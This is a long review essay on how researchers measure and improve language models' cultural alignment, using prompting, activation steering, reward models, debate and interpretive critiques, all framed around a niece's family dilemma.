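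Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, found the same problem with newer models and a different questionnaire. They gave Hofstede's 24 questions to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with prompts such as "You are an average person from France answering a survey question". They added up the gaps between the model's scores and the country's real scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models had scores closest to those of the United States.

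The prompts reduced the total distance across six countries for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 points to 792, about 24 percent, while GPT-4.1's fell by less than 4 percent. Llama 3.1's total rose by 38 percent, though it had started as the lowest. For the eight models combined, results improved for India, Japan, China and the United States, but got slightly worse for Iran and clearly worse for France. When told to be French, all eight models gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones, by 72 points on average.

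Some models changed their answers a great deal, but in the wrong way. GPT-5's answers were 84 points from China's when it answered as an average Iranian, but 181 points away when it answered as an average Chinese person. It seems to have given generically non-Western answers that only weakly reflected the specific country. The exact figures deserve some caution, because average answers to 10 of the 24 questions hardly varied between models and countries, so a few questions produced most of the differences.

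### Searching for better instructions

These failures may come from the prompt rather than a lack of knowledge. If so, a better prompt should help, even with countries that weren't used to design it. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open models with the same values map in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*.

They used DSPy, a software framework that treats a prompt as something to optimise. One model proposes alternative instructions, and the model under test answers the ten survey questions for a set of training countries under each of them. The software scores every instruction by the average distance d between the answers and the real positions of the n countries:

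score = −(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

An optimiser keeps the best instructions, tries new variations and repeats. The researchers trained on 80 percent of the countries and tested on the other 20 percent, rotating until every country had been in the test group. The table shows the average distance under three conditions: no country in the prompt, the handwritten line "You are a citizen of" followed by the country, and the most successful optimiser.

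| Model | No country | Handwritten prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

This is some of the best evidence for the view. The optimiser never saw the survey results of the test countries, yet four of the five models came closer to them with its instructions than with the handwritten prompt. Llama 4 in particular must have been able to give much better answers than the handwritten prompt brought out. However, an instruction could reduce the distance without drawing on any cultural knowledge, for example by discouraging extreme answers. The method also depends on a capable model to propose the instructions. When a model with only 1 billion parameters proposed them for the same optimiser, the results were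 worse than with the handwritten prompt for three of the five models.

### Changing the model's activations

Developers with access to a model's internals can change its behavior without using the prompt. Activation steering does this by changing the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes text, leaving its trained weights unchanged. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) applied it to three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, for Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

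They first turned the ten map questions into 600 dilemmas with two options. One asks whether an employee would support replacing religious holidays with elective ones. Models often dodge direct questions about values, so the researchers ignored what the model wrote and read off how likely it was to choose each option. If the model's raw scores for the secular and traditional options are a and b, then

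probability of the secular option = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Next, they ran the model on each training dilemma twice, once followed by the secular option and once by the traditional one, and averaged the difference in activations. This gave a direction, v, that stands for "more secular". They found a direction for self-expression in the same way. While the model worked on new dilemmas, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations h in four of its layers:

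h′ = h + αv

A larger α gives a stronger push, and a negative one reverses it.

For India, Qwen's default position was 3.59 units from the survey results. Telling the model it was a person born and living in India barely reduced the distance, to 3.48. A detailed profile reduced it to 2.40, and the profile combined with steering reduced it to 0.63. Llama was much harder to move, and the same combination reduced its distance only from 2.45 to 1.86.

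The 0.63 is an impressive result for controlling Qwen's answers, but it is weak evidence of what Qwen already knew, because the profile listed India's average answers to the same ten survey questions. The researchers also set α for each country by minimising the distance to that country's real position. The profiles describe the typical Dane as "Not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "Not at all happy", although both countries usually do well in happiness surveys, so the scale may have been reversed.

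Steering was also imprecise. Pushing a model along one axis of the map moved it 72 to 81 percent as far along the other. The two axes are correlated in human data too, so the models may have learned a real connection, but this makes it hard to represent a country like Russia, where people tend to be secular without being especially self-expressive. Steering reduced general ability as well, and in the worst case Gemma's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 61 to 53 percent.

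### Training a model to use what it knows

A weaker version of the view is that models have the knowledge but need some training to apply it. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to provide this training with a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers to help it improve. They collected about 1,600 norms from existing test sets and had GPT-5.5 build everyday scenarios around them for 19 cultures. Other copies of GPT-5.5 checked that each scenario gave enough clues to work out the norm without stating it.

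A range of models then answered the scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers from 1 to 5 for how appropriate the suggested action was. The reward model learned from pairs of answers to the same question. If it gives the better answer a score r₁ and the worse one r₂, its predicted probability that the first is better is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

and training adjusts its scores to make this probability as high as possible.

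In one test scenario, colleagues at a German workplace give a departing coworker a farewell present. A polite, generic answer is to thank everyone warmly and open it later in private. The scenario is based on the norm that people in Germany open a gift when they receive it, so the adapted answer is to open it in front of the group. General-purpose reward models preferred the generic answer, while the CRISP model preferred the adapted one.

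In the final stage, the model being trained writes eight answers to each question, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A model whose answers tended to put off opening presents would therefore shift towards opening them immediately when the setting called for it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the two gift answers for a comparison of reward models, so they illustrate what the training rewards, not how one model's answers changed during training.

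Training improved the answers of all three models tested. On 222 new scenarios, the average grade of Qwen3-4B rose from 3.27 to 3.69, and to 3.86 when Yuan and colleagues added a second reward for reasoning that recognised the relevant norm. The test norms were not among the training norms, so the models can't simply have memorised them. That fits the idea that they already knew many of the norms and learned to look for them. But training lowered the quality of answers where the models had clearly recognised the norm from the start.

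The same GPT model graded the training answers and the test answers, so some of the gain may come from learning what that model tends to score highly. Its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators, however. Results were more mixed on CultureForest, a separate test with its own grading system. With both rewards, Qwen3-4B rose from 56.2 to 60.3 and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 39.9 to 53.7, though part of the DeepSeek gain came from fewer badly formatted answers. Qwen3-8B fell from 60.1 to 58.8, though it rose by about half a point when badly formatted answers were left out.

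Fine-tuning on survey answers is simpler. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) had three models answer "How important is God in your life?" as members of 63 groups, defined by country, sex, age and education, in China, Slovakia and the United States. They asked the question 100 times for each group and compared the spread of answers with that of real respondents. They measured the difference as the smallest total shift that would turn one set of answers into the other, scaled from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible difference).

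For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, the Polish model Bielik-11B chose 5 out of 10 in 90 percent of its answers, while 37 percent of the real respondents chose 10. The distance between the model's answers and theirs was 0.365. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B did worst on Chinese respondents, rating God as far more important than most of them do, so a model does not necessarily represent the people of the country it comes from.

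The researchers then trained Bielik on the answers that its five worst-served groups, all American, had given to 236 questions unrelated to religion. This took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. On the question about God, the average mismatch for those groups fell by 16.8 percent, which suggests that what the model learned about them applied beyond the training topics. But the five worst-served groups were now all elderly Chinese people. Before the training, Bielik had been closer to Chinese respondents than to Slovaks or Americans, so the training that improved its match with Americans probably worsened its match with Chinese people.

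### From surveys to conversations

Most of these gains are in survey answers, such as rating the importance of God as an average Jordanian would, and people rarely ask chatbots to do that. Tao et al. and Eren et al. both call for tests on longer pieces of writing.

The dilemmas of Dang and colleagues differ only slightly from surveys, but the simple country prompt brought the models reliably closer to the target in only 1 of 12 combinations of model and country. Almost the same prompt had helped GPT-4o with most countries. The models tested on the dilemmas had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, so either their size or the new format could explain the poor result.

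*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* applied cultural prompting to a more practical task, in which models judged how depressed a friend was and whether to recommend a therapist. The prompts appeared to change the assessments, but the effect may have depended on the model. Jeripity Venkata's experiment used written advice, which is closer still to ordinary use, and naming Japan apparently led the models to exaggerate Japanese culture. Naming a country thus seems to carry a risk of exaggeration in both survey answers and advice.

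CRISP avoids the problem of transfer by training on written advice from the start. With the main reward alone, it also raised Qwen3-4B's score on a yes-or-no quiz on cultural knowledge from 73 to 80 percent. But each scenario ends after a single answer, and the grader treats one norm as correct for the whole country.

### When the prompt contains the norm

A country's name gives a model little context. The niece from the first section gave her chatbot something more useful when she wrote that nobody in her family says no to an elder outright. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a rule like that can help. Seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters read about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries and judged whether the characters' behaviour was acceptable, unacceptable or neither. Adding the relevant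 rule to the prompt raised their average accuracy from 49 to 67 percent.

Stating the rules should have made much less difference if the models had already known them and only needed to be told the country. Even when given the rules, the models still misjudged a third of the stories. To improve on this, the researchers had pairs of models debate. Each model gave a verdict, commented on the other's and then answered again. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, settled any remaining disagreements.

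Across 21 pairs of models, debate raised average accuracy to 76.3 percent. The share of stories that both models got right rose from 30 percent before debate to 64 percent after it, so the larger model wasn't responsible for all the improvement. But the larger model scored 79.2 percent when it answered alone with the rule in its prompt. Debate is therefore mainly useful to someone who has several small models and can't run a big one for every question. It also made accuracy slightly more even across regions.

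The models had the most trouble with stories in which the characters neither followed nor broke the rule, and debate helped most with these. Such mistakes come more from misapplying a rule than from not knowing a culture. A chatbot could make the same kind of mistake with the niece, for example by treating an offer of a smaller gift as a refusal. Today's strongest models would probably make fewer of these mistakes than small models from 2024, but they would still have to work out which of her options her family would count as saying no.

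## The view that culture is not a variable

Researchers who use cultural prompting, steering or reward models treat a culture as something they can name, measure and adjust. Many anthropologists and humanities scholars object, because they see culture as the process by which people give meaning to what they and others do. Suppose the niece's uncle replies to her message with "Don't worry, we will manage." He may be excusing her or reproaching her, and no national average can determine which.

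### Twitches and winks

The classic statement of this view is *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), in which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys quickly close their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both. A third boy then mocks the wink with a clumsy imitation, which he may have practised in front of a mirror. The first winker may also have been pretending, to make outsiders suspect a plot. A thin description reports only the eyelid's movement, while a thick description explains what each boy was doing, which depends on his purpose, his audience and a code they share.

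Geertz's own example is a story he heard in Morocco about events in 1912. Robbers from a Berber tribe attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen. By local custom the tribe owed him several times the value of his goods, so he and a friendly sheikh's men seized the tribe's flock and negotiated a payment of 500 sheep. The French, who had recently taken control and had banned the trade pacts behind this custom, didn't believe his account. They jailed him as a spy and kept the sheep. Cohen and both tribes saw the sheep as compensation, while the French took them as a sign that he was colluding with rebels. The label "Moroccan" would explain little of this, and neither would a list of norms, because, as Geertz points out, everyone involved could have chosen differently.

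Geertz also rejected the anthropologist Ward Goodenough's definition of a society's culture as whatever a person must know or believe to behave acceptably to its members. Under that definition, describing a culture means writing rules that would let an outsider pass for a native, which Geertz called "an ethnographic algorithm". Much AI research has a similar goal, such as when a model is prompted to answer a survey as an average Jordanian. Geertz wanted to converse with people rather than imitate them, and he thought conversing was much harder than most of us recognise. Similarly, the niece needs a chatbot that can help her work out how her uncle will take a message, not one that could pass for her cousin.

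Knowledge of norms is still useful, but for Geertz it is only the start. He accepts that nobody can wink without knowing what counts as winking. Similarly, a model that knew nothing about how families in a user's country treat elders would be a poor adviser.

Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, apply a similar criticism to training data. They argue that AI researchers usually reduce culture to a region, nationality, language or ethnic group, although the word also covers the works that people create. Whoever selects and labels a dataset also brings a point of view to it. Klein and colleagues therefore advise developers to stop trying to build a "representative" dataset and to document whose perspective their dataset contains.

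### What would change in a multiple-choice test

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational hermeneutics*, turn the objection into proposals for testing AI. They take three difficulties from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and call them situatedness, plurality and ambiguity. They don't work through a test question, but the niece's problem can serve as an example. An ordinary question might name her country, ask how a woman should refuse to pay her cousin's fees, and offer four options, with only "ask an older relative to speak first" marked correct.

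Situatedness means that an action has meaning only in context and that every interpretation comes from a point of view. The item would have to mention that the uncle once paid for the woman's schooling, and its designers would have to state whose judgement the answer key reflects. Plurality means that several interpretations can be valid at once. The niece's mother might choose the older relative and her brother might choose a frank phone call, so the scoring would have to accept both answers or compare the model's answers with the spread of people's answers. Ambiguity means that interpretations can conflict without either being a mistake. If the item included the uncle's "we will manage", a model should earn credit for recognising both readings and drafting a reply that works for either.

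Kommers and colleagues then offer three principles for building tests. First, tests should be iterative, so the item would continue over several turns. The niece might add that her mother and uncle are not speaking, and the model would have to revise its advice. Second, tests should include people as well as machines. Women in similar situations would write their messages with the model's help, and researchers would study the conversations as well as the final drafts. Third, tests should measure cultural context, so researchers would ask why an answer suits these people in this setting. Some existing tests do part of this. One that Kommers and colleagues cite contrasts the norms of Chinese and American viewers of AI-generated videos, though it still groups people by nationality.

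The proposals include no experiment, so it is unclear whether such tests would rank models differently from multiple-choice ones. One of the theoretical arguments is also imprecise. Kommers and colleagues call generative systems "context machines" and see a form of plurality in how a model assigns probabilities to many possible next words. But those words may differ only in phrasing. A model can give similar probabilities to "uncle" and "relative" without representing the uncle's view and the niece's as two readings of the same event.

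### Whether prediction leads to stereotypes

In *Culture machines* (2024), the applied linguist Rodney Jones makes the stronger claim that a chatbot will always tend towards stereotypes, however diverse its training data, because language models reproduce probable patterns and stereotypes dominate human writing. Scholars in his field often say that culture is a verb, meaning something people do, and Jones thinks that models turn it back into a noun, meaning a thing.

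Jones asked ChatGPT to describe New York's birds in the voice of an African American birdwatcher. The reply compared the peregrine falcon to Jay-Z and the robin to Aretha Franklin. It sounded to Jones like a white person doing an impression, and nothing like Christian Cooper, a Black birdwatcher who has written a book on the subject. When Jones asked for a joke about an African American birdwatcher, ChatGPT warned against stereotypes and told a joke about a bird with a pencil, leaving out the birdwatcher. Yet race can matter a great deal to a birdwatcher. A white woman once threatened to call the police on Cooper while he was watching birds in Central Park.

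The examples are convincing, but "always" doesn't follow from how models work. Training on text teaches a model to match how often things occur in that text. Suppose 60 percent of passages about a group repeat a stereotype. A model that has learned this perfectly, and samples its answers in proportion to those frequencies, will repeat the stereotype 60 percent of the time. It will do so every time only if it always picks the most likely answer. A model also takes the whole prompt into account, so "African American" and "birdwatcher" together could lead it to draw on writing by people like Cooper instead of producing a rapper who likes robins.

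Post-training can make the typical answer much more dominant. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes this to a term in preference training that keeps the model close to its earlier version. The strength of the term is β. If the model at first finds two answers equally likely, and a share p of raters prefers the first, the standard objective leads to

odds of the first answer = (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

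When 60 percent of raters prefer the first answer and β is 0.1, the model favors that answer by odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and gives it 98 percent of the time. If β were 1, the model would match the raters' 60–40 split. The paper proposes a modified objective that lets developers control variety separately, so this part of the problem is a design choice.

Other work also points to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which imitating example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, a model's repeated answers all meant the same thing for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in a test of truthfulness. This is less worrying than it sounds, because factual questions often have one right answer. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that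 some models give more varied answers than the data they are supposed to match. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites experiments in which models kept giving the same answer when asked to draw one at random, but could correctly describe the full range of answers in a single reply. A user who asks for several ways to read the uncle's remark may therefore get a better answer than one who asks what he meant.

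Variety alone would not solve the problem, since a model could produce many different caricatures. The part of Jones's argument that holds up better is that if outsiders wrote most of what a model has read about a group, even a perfect copy of that text will contain their view of the group. How far this is true varies by group, so researchers have to check each group separately. The evidence on countries is mixed. Naming Japan led models to exaggerate how group-minded Japanese people are, but the September 2026 study of everyday norms found that models made societies look more alike than they are.

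### When safeguards hide the group

The joke without its African American character suggests that training against stereotypes can teach a model to avoid the subject. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for a related effect by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. In explicit prompts, they asked whether the model agreed with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons. In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

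Post-training reduced agreement with the explicit statements from 49.6 to 8.1 percent, but on the implicit prompts the share of answers that paired "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. Random pairing would give 50 percent. To find out why, Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from a smaller Llama 3 model and inserted them into a prompt that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. The post-trained version's activations favoured colour, while the original's favoured neither by much. The team suggests that the safeguards only take effect when the model represents race. In line with this, substituting activations from a prompt clearly about race reduced the biased pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 percent.

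Part of this result has a more innocent explanation. A model that reads "black" as a colour may pair it with "revolver" because many guns are black. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained 70B model made the biased pairing only 38.5 percent of the time. The model had the most trouble when a word could refer to race but didn't have to, whereas Jones had mentioned race outright and ChatGPT dropped it, so the two cases may have different causes. Both show that a model can pass a direct test for prejudice and still handle a group badly, and the activation experiment suggests that more attention to race can sometimes reduce bias. However, the systems date from 2024 or earlier, and neither case shows that safeguards must work this way.

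### Following culture through a conversation

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, apply Geertz's idea to a model's replies. They want "thick outputs", which reflect what something means to the people involved as well as getting the facts right. They say this requires a model to represent a suitably limited cultural setting, be able to write with cultural nuance, and tie its answer to the context and intentions in the user's prompt. For the niece, the last requirement means using what she said about refusing elders.

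Orlowski and colleagues conclude that only a particular interaction can be culturally aligned. On this view, a score for how well a model is aligned with Singapore makes little sense, because the same model may serve one Singaporean well and misunderstand the next. They compare culture to a fractal, which shows new detail at every scale, and advise developers to choose a specific setting instead of trying to cover everything. That advice is practical for a clinic or a bank, but developers of a general chatbot can't choose its setting in advance. The chatbot would have to learn about the niece's family during the conversation, which requires meta-cultural competence.

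In August 2026, Dai, Shen and colleagues, in *Don't Box Me In*, proposed a way to follow culture from one turn to the next. Their system, DyCAC, needs no extra training. A language model first extracts facts, feelings and cultural cues from the latest message. It then selects several countries whose communication style seems to fit, each represented by its scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. For each country i, it estimates how plausible that origin is (πᵢ) and how naturally the message fits it (ℓᵢ). The country's weight is

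qᵢ = πᵢℓᵢ ÷ (π₁ℓ₁ + π₂ℓ₂ + …)

Suppose two countries seem equally likely at first, but the speaker's message fits the first four times as well as the second. The system gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so if their individualism scores are 90 and 40, the weighted average is 80. To limit its reliance on national scores, the system also estimates the speaker's style directly from the conversation. If that estimate is 60 and both numbers count equally, the final score is 70. Anything above 65 counts as high, so the system would frame its suggestions in terms of personal choice. It repeats this calculation at every turn, and separately keeps a record of what the other speaker seems to believe and want.

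Dai and colleagues tested the system on SOTOPIA, a set of role-plays in which AI characters pursue social goals and GPT-4o grades them. The average score rose from 3.56 to 3.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.67 to 3.82 for Gemma 4 26B. They also used CEDAR, which asks what emotion a situation would evoke, where the correct answer varies by culture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on its text-only questions, averaged over seven languages.

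| Method | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|
| No added method | 31.4 | 37.1 |
| Debate between two models | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| Single best-matching country | 41.2 | 40.8 |
| DyCAC's changing mixture | 41.9 | 41.8 |

The complete system clearly improves on a plain model, but the mixture scores only about one point higher than a version that uses a single country, and barely beats the debate method of Ki and colleagues. On questions with images, the mixture's advantage over a single country was 2.6 points for Gemma and 0.5 for Qwen. The evidence for the title's claim about not boxing people in is therefore a fairly small difference in scores.

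The system also probably does not track culture. In 70 percent of the SOTOPIA conversations, the country with the most weight changed more than twice, but people rarely change culture several times in one chat. DyCAC helped more in these conversations than in the others. In an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, the other speaker first points out that one of them could go free, and the system gives most weight to individualist profiles such as that of the United States. As the talk becomes more cooperative, the system shifts to a collectivist profile. A simpler description of this change is that the negotiation was going well. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Hofstede's scores describe whole countries and miss subcultures, but DyCAC still treats culture as a variable, which it updates at every turn.

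### Making context measurable

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *Computational hermeneutics*, argues that language models can make cultural context "legible" at scale. The term comes from the political scientist James Scott, who used it for what a state can see and process. A music service, for example, records which songs people play, but not whether they were working or at a party. Large institutions have relied on thin numbers of this kind because only human analysts could write and interpret thick descriptions, and there were never enough analysts. Language models could now do part of that work.

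As early evidence, they cite studies in which models identified dog whistles, phrases that sound harmless to most people but carry a political message for a few. Identifying dog whistles is close to telling a wink from a twitch, but it is probably easier than interpreting the uncle, because people have written about many dog whistles but not about how he reproaches his relatives.

Their most concrete proposal builds on qualitative coding, a standard method in the social sciences. A researcher defines a feature in words and scores how strongly it appears in each text, for example from 0 to 3. Kommers and colleagues suggest that a model could write a new scoring scheme for each setting and apply it, while human coders check a sample. For the niece's message, one feature might be whether it lets her uncle keep his dignity. Each score would come with a description of what it means.

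The proposal also describes two risks. The method might impose one culture's standard everywhere and make that imposition harder to notice, or a government might use automated interpretation to monitor its citizens. The loss of variety in post-training increases the first risk. A thousand human coders would disagree about the uncle, but one model scoring millions of conversations might apply the same typical reading to all of them. The proposal is a position paper, so nobody has yet shown that the method would work at the scale it describes.

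Developers still need some kind of score to choose between versions of a model, and methods such as CRISP can't train one without it. An ethnographer can't sit in on every conversation. Orlowski and colleagues want user feedback and fieldwork to play a larger part, but they recognise that benchmarks are attractive because they make models easy to compare. Geertz himself considered interpretation's tendency to escape systematic assessment a serious fault, and he judged an account by whether it could tell winks from twitches.

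A test could apply that standard directly by putting the uncle's "we will manage" into two family histories, one where people who know such families agree that he is forgiving her and one where they agree that he is reproaching her. A model that relied on the country's average would give the same advice both times and fail at least once. Writing and checking enough of these pairs would be slow and expensive, and they would not help much in detecting a general lean towards one part of the world. Survey comparisons are still a cheaper way to do that.

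## The view that models must notice and negotiate differences

The niece knows how her uncle uses "we will manage", so a chatbot could ask her. Some researchers think that meta-cultural competence, which includes noticing when to ask and learning from the answer, matters more than storing facts about more and more cultures. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) makes a detailed case for this view.

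Their argument starts from the number of cultures. They count as a culture any group that shares a way of life, defined by any mix of traits such as region, religion, age or interests. Dog lovers from Albuquerque are one example. Most such groups are small and have left little text. Since everyone belongs to many groups, almost everyone belongs to some that a model has learned poorly. Suppose a model has learned 90 percent of groups well and a person belongs to ten, chosen independently. The chance that the model has learned all ten well is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 percent. Cultures also change, and people learn much of their own culture from experiences that nobody writes down.

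*Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from research with citizens and health professionals in Latin America. It points to the many worldviews within Peru alone and argues that even "cultural omniscience" would not be enough for a system to determine what suits a particular person. It suggests basing systems on humility, so that they learn about people by talking to them.

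Lists of facts can still be worth compiling, because a few well-documented customs may cover most of the requests a chatbot receives. Saha and colleagues concede that relying on stored knowledge may be practical for now, but they expect it to fail as the range of users grows.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

To show what they want instead, they extend a thought experiment that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020 to argue that text alone cannot teach a system what words mean. In their version, a shipwreck separates two pairs of friends, leaving one member of each pair on island A and the other on island B. The friends find an undersea telegraph cable and chat over it, one pair at a time. An octopus that knows nothing about life on land, but is extremely good at statistical patterns, taps the cable. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers the people on island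 A itself, imitating whichever friend they expect. Nobody notices, because it has learned both pairs' habits.

Then another shipwreck strands a third pair, one on each island. Someone on island A sends a message asking whether the newcomer's friend is on island B and can talk. The octopus has never seen these two communicate, and Saha and colleagues consider four things it could do.

The octopus could reply that the friend isn't there. That would be prudent, but the octopus doesn't understand the request well enough to choose this reply for that reason. An AI product would do the equivalent by refusing to serve people from unfamiliar cultures.

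It could answer from its old patterns. The newcomer would find the replies strange and might decide that the shipwreck had affected the friend's mind. As more pairs arrived and had the same experience, the islanders would start to suspect the cable. Saha and colleagues compare this to models that invent facts about cultures they know little about, and to users who adapt their style to suit the model.

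It could reconnect the cable at fixed intervals, listen for a while and then cut it again. This resembles periodically training a model on new cultural data. Some listening periods would contain nothing new, and some newcomers would arrive just after one ended.

Finally, the octopus could watch for messages that fit none of the patterns it knows, keep the conversation going while it reconnects the cable, and resume answering once it has learned the new pattern. Saha and colleagues prefer this strategy because the octopus learns when it needs to, and the strategy works for cultures nobody planned for.

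The analogy supports detecting a change over following a timetable, but it is little help in understanding how a chatbot would learn afterwards. The octopus learns by listening to the real friend on island B. When the niece writes to a chatbot, it has no trusted cousin's replies to study, so it has to learn from her. The octopus never asks a question, so the story can't show that asking works. The octopus also wants to avoid being caught, so it bluffs to keep the conversation going, while an honest assistant would admit that it was unsure. Finally, the octopus has no information about the third pair, whereas a large model has read something about most places. A vague or outdated impression of the niece's family may be harder to recognise as inadequate than a completely new pattern.

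### Noticing, explaining and asking

Saha and colleagues draw on the linguist Farzad Sharifian, who divided the human version of the skill into variation awareness, explication and negotiation.

Variation awareness is the understanding that practices, beliefs and expressions differ between cultures, and that one's own are only one version. If a user asks how much money to give at a wedding, an assistant without this awareness names a sum, while one with it says that guests give cash in some places and choose from a gift list in others, and asks where the wedding is and how well the user knows the couple.

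Explication means making an idea clear to someone who may not share it. Suppose the assistant has advised the niece to "set a boundary" with her uncle. It could add that the phrase here means telling him once what she can't pay, that it isn't suggesting she break with him, and that some families would still see such a boundary as a break.

Negotiation means asking what someone means by an expression that may have more than its literal meaning. The niece pastes in her uncle's reply, "Don't worry, we will manage." The assistant asks whether he says this when he considers a matter closed or when he is hurt. She answers that he said it to her brother and then didn't call for a month. The assistant drops the cheerful thank-you note it was going to suggest and helps her write to her mother first.

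### Measuring awareness of variation

Saha and colleagues propose a measure for the first of these skills. About two thirds of countries drive on the right and one third on the left. A model that hears only "Which side do people drive on?" should therefore be unsure, and naming a country should make it sure. They measure uncertainty as entropy. If a model gives the possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

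H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

For driving, the true value is 0.92 when no country is named and 0 when one is. The score for variation awareness is the average drop across n countries:

Δ = [(H without a country − H for country 1) + … + (H without a country − H for country n)] ÷ n

They tried this on the small Llama 3.1-8B, with 25 questions about everyday customs in five countries.

| Country named | Average drop in uncertainty | Questions where uncertainty fell | Correct answers |
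|---|---|---|---|
| China | −0.023 | 40% | 44% |
| India | −0.049 | 48% | 44% |
| Iran | −0.293 | 24% | 44% |
| Kenya | −0.114 | 40% | 48% |
| United States | 0.094 | 48% | 36% |

Naming the country made the model slightly less certain, on average, for four of the five countries. It became more certain only for the United States, where it gave the fewest correct answers, so its confidence was a poor guide to its knowledge. Saha and colleagues present this only as a demonstration, and the results varied so much from question to question that the averages are unreliable.

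The measure also assumes that a person's country determines the right answer, which is true for driving but not for how to refuse an uncle. A model that became certain of its answer once told where the niece lives would score well on Δ while stereotyping her. For explication and negotiation, Saha and colleagues suggest measuring how much information a system needs from a user before it understands, but they have not tested this.

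### A "culturally self-aware" model

*CALM*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper by Shen, Cai and colleagues, describes a working system that they call culturally self-aware. The system adds several trained components to Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model.

CALM first represents each text in three ways: what it asks for, its explicit cultural terms (such as idioms, honorifics and titles), and its implicit style (such as tone, formality and indirectness). Training moves the cultural features of similar texts from the same cultural group closer together and those from different groups farther apart. The group labels come from language, region or community.

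The system then links explicit features to implicit ones, so it can treat an honorific and a deferential tone as parts of one pattern. Small specialist networks process the result, some focusing on how much people leave unsaid, others on how they manage relationships or what they consider proper. CALM combines their outputs into a list of numbers, I, which Shen and colleagues call its cultural identity.

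Using I, the system writes itself an instruction, which might begin "In a hierarchical society, it is customary to", and produces an answer. Another component then estimates which cultural profile the answer reflects, I′, and compares the two:

similarity = (I · I′) ÷ (|I| × |I′|)

If the similarity is below a set threshold, CALM revises I and answers again, at most once.

The team tested CALM on CultureAtlas, a set of true and false statements about customs in 193 countries. CALM's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.1 out of 100, compared with 93.1 for GPT-4 and 73.7 for the best of the older open models. CALM did better than GPT-4 at judging whether people in five English-speaking countries would find a post hateful, with 83.7 percent correct against 78.2. Removing the self-checking loop, including the self-written instruction, lowered the CultureAtlas score by 3.8 points,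 and removing the stage that links and specialises the cultural features lowered it by 9.0.

Shen and colleagues credit these results to the design, not the model's size. But size seems to matter a lot, since in their own figures the same design scored 76.8 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 81.2 with 14 billion and 89.1 with 32 billion. The main comparisons also leave out Qwen3-32B without the added components, so it is hard to tell how much CALM improved it.

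The term "self-aware" overstates what the loop does, which is check whether two estimates of a cultural profile agree. If CALM mistook the niece for someone from a group that values frankness, a frank answer would match that profile and pass the check. The loop can catch an answer that departs from the system's first guess, but it can't detect that the guess was wrong. It also doesn't ask the user anything or report any doubt. It is therefore a method for consistency, which may help flexibility but is not reflexivity. Shen and colleagues say that words such as "reflect" don't imply human-like cognition, and they warn against using CALM as an adviser in culturally sensitive situations.

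### Whether models ask

Ordinary chatbots often don't ask either. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), a Black participant asked ChatGPT about social anxiety that went back to being in a minority at school. ChatGPT gave advice without asking about those circumstances. It told an Asian participant to confide in a friend, and the participant objected that this "assumes a culture where mental health is easy to talk about".

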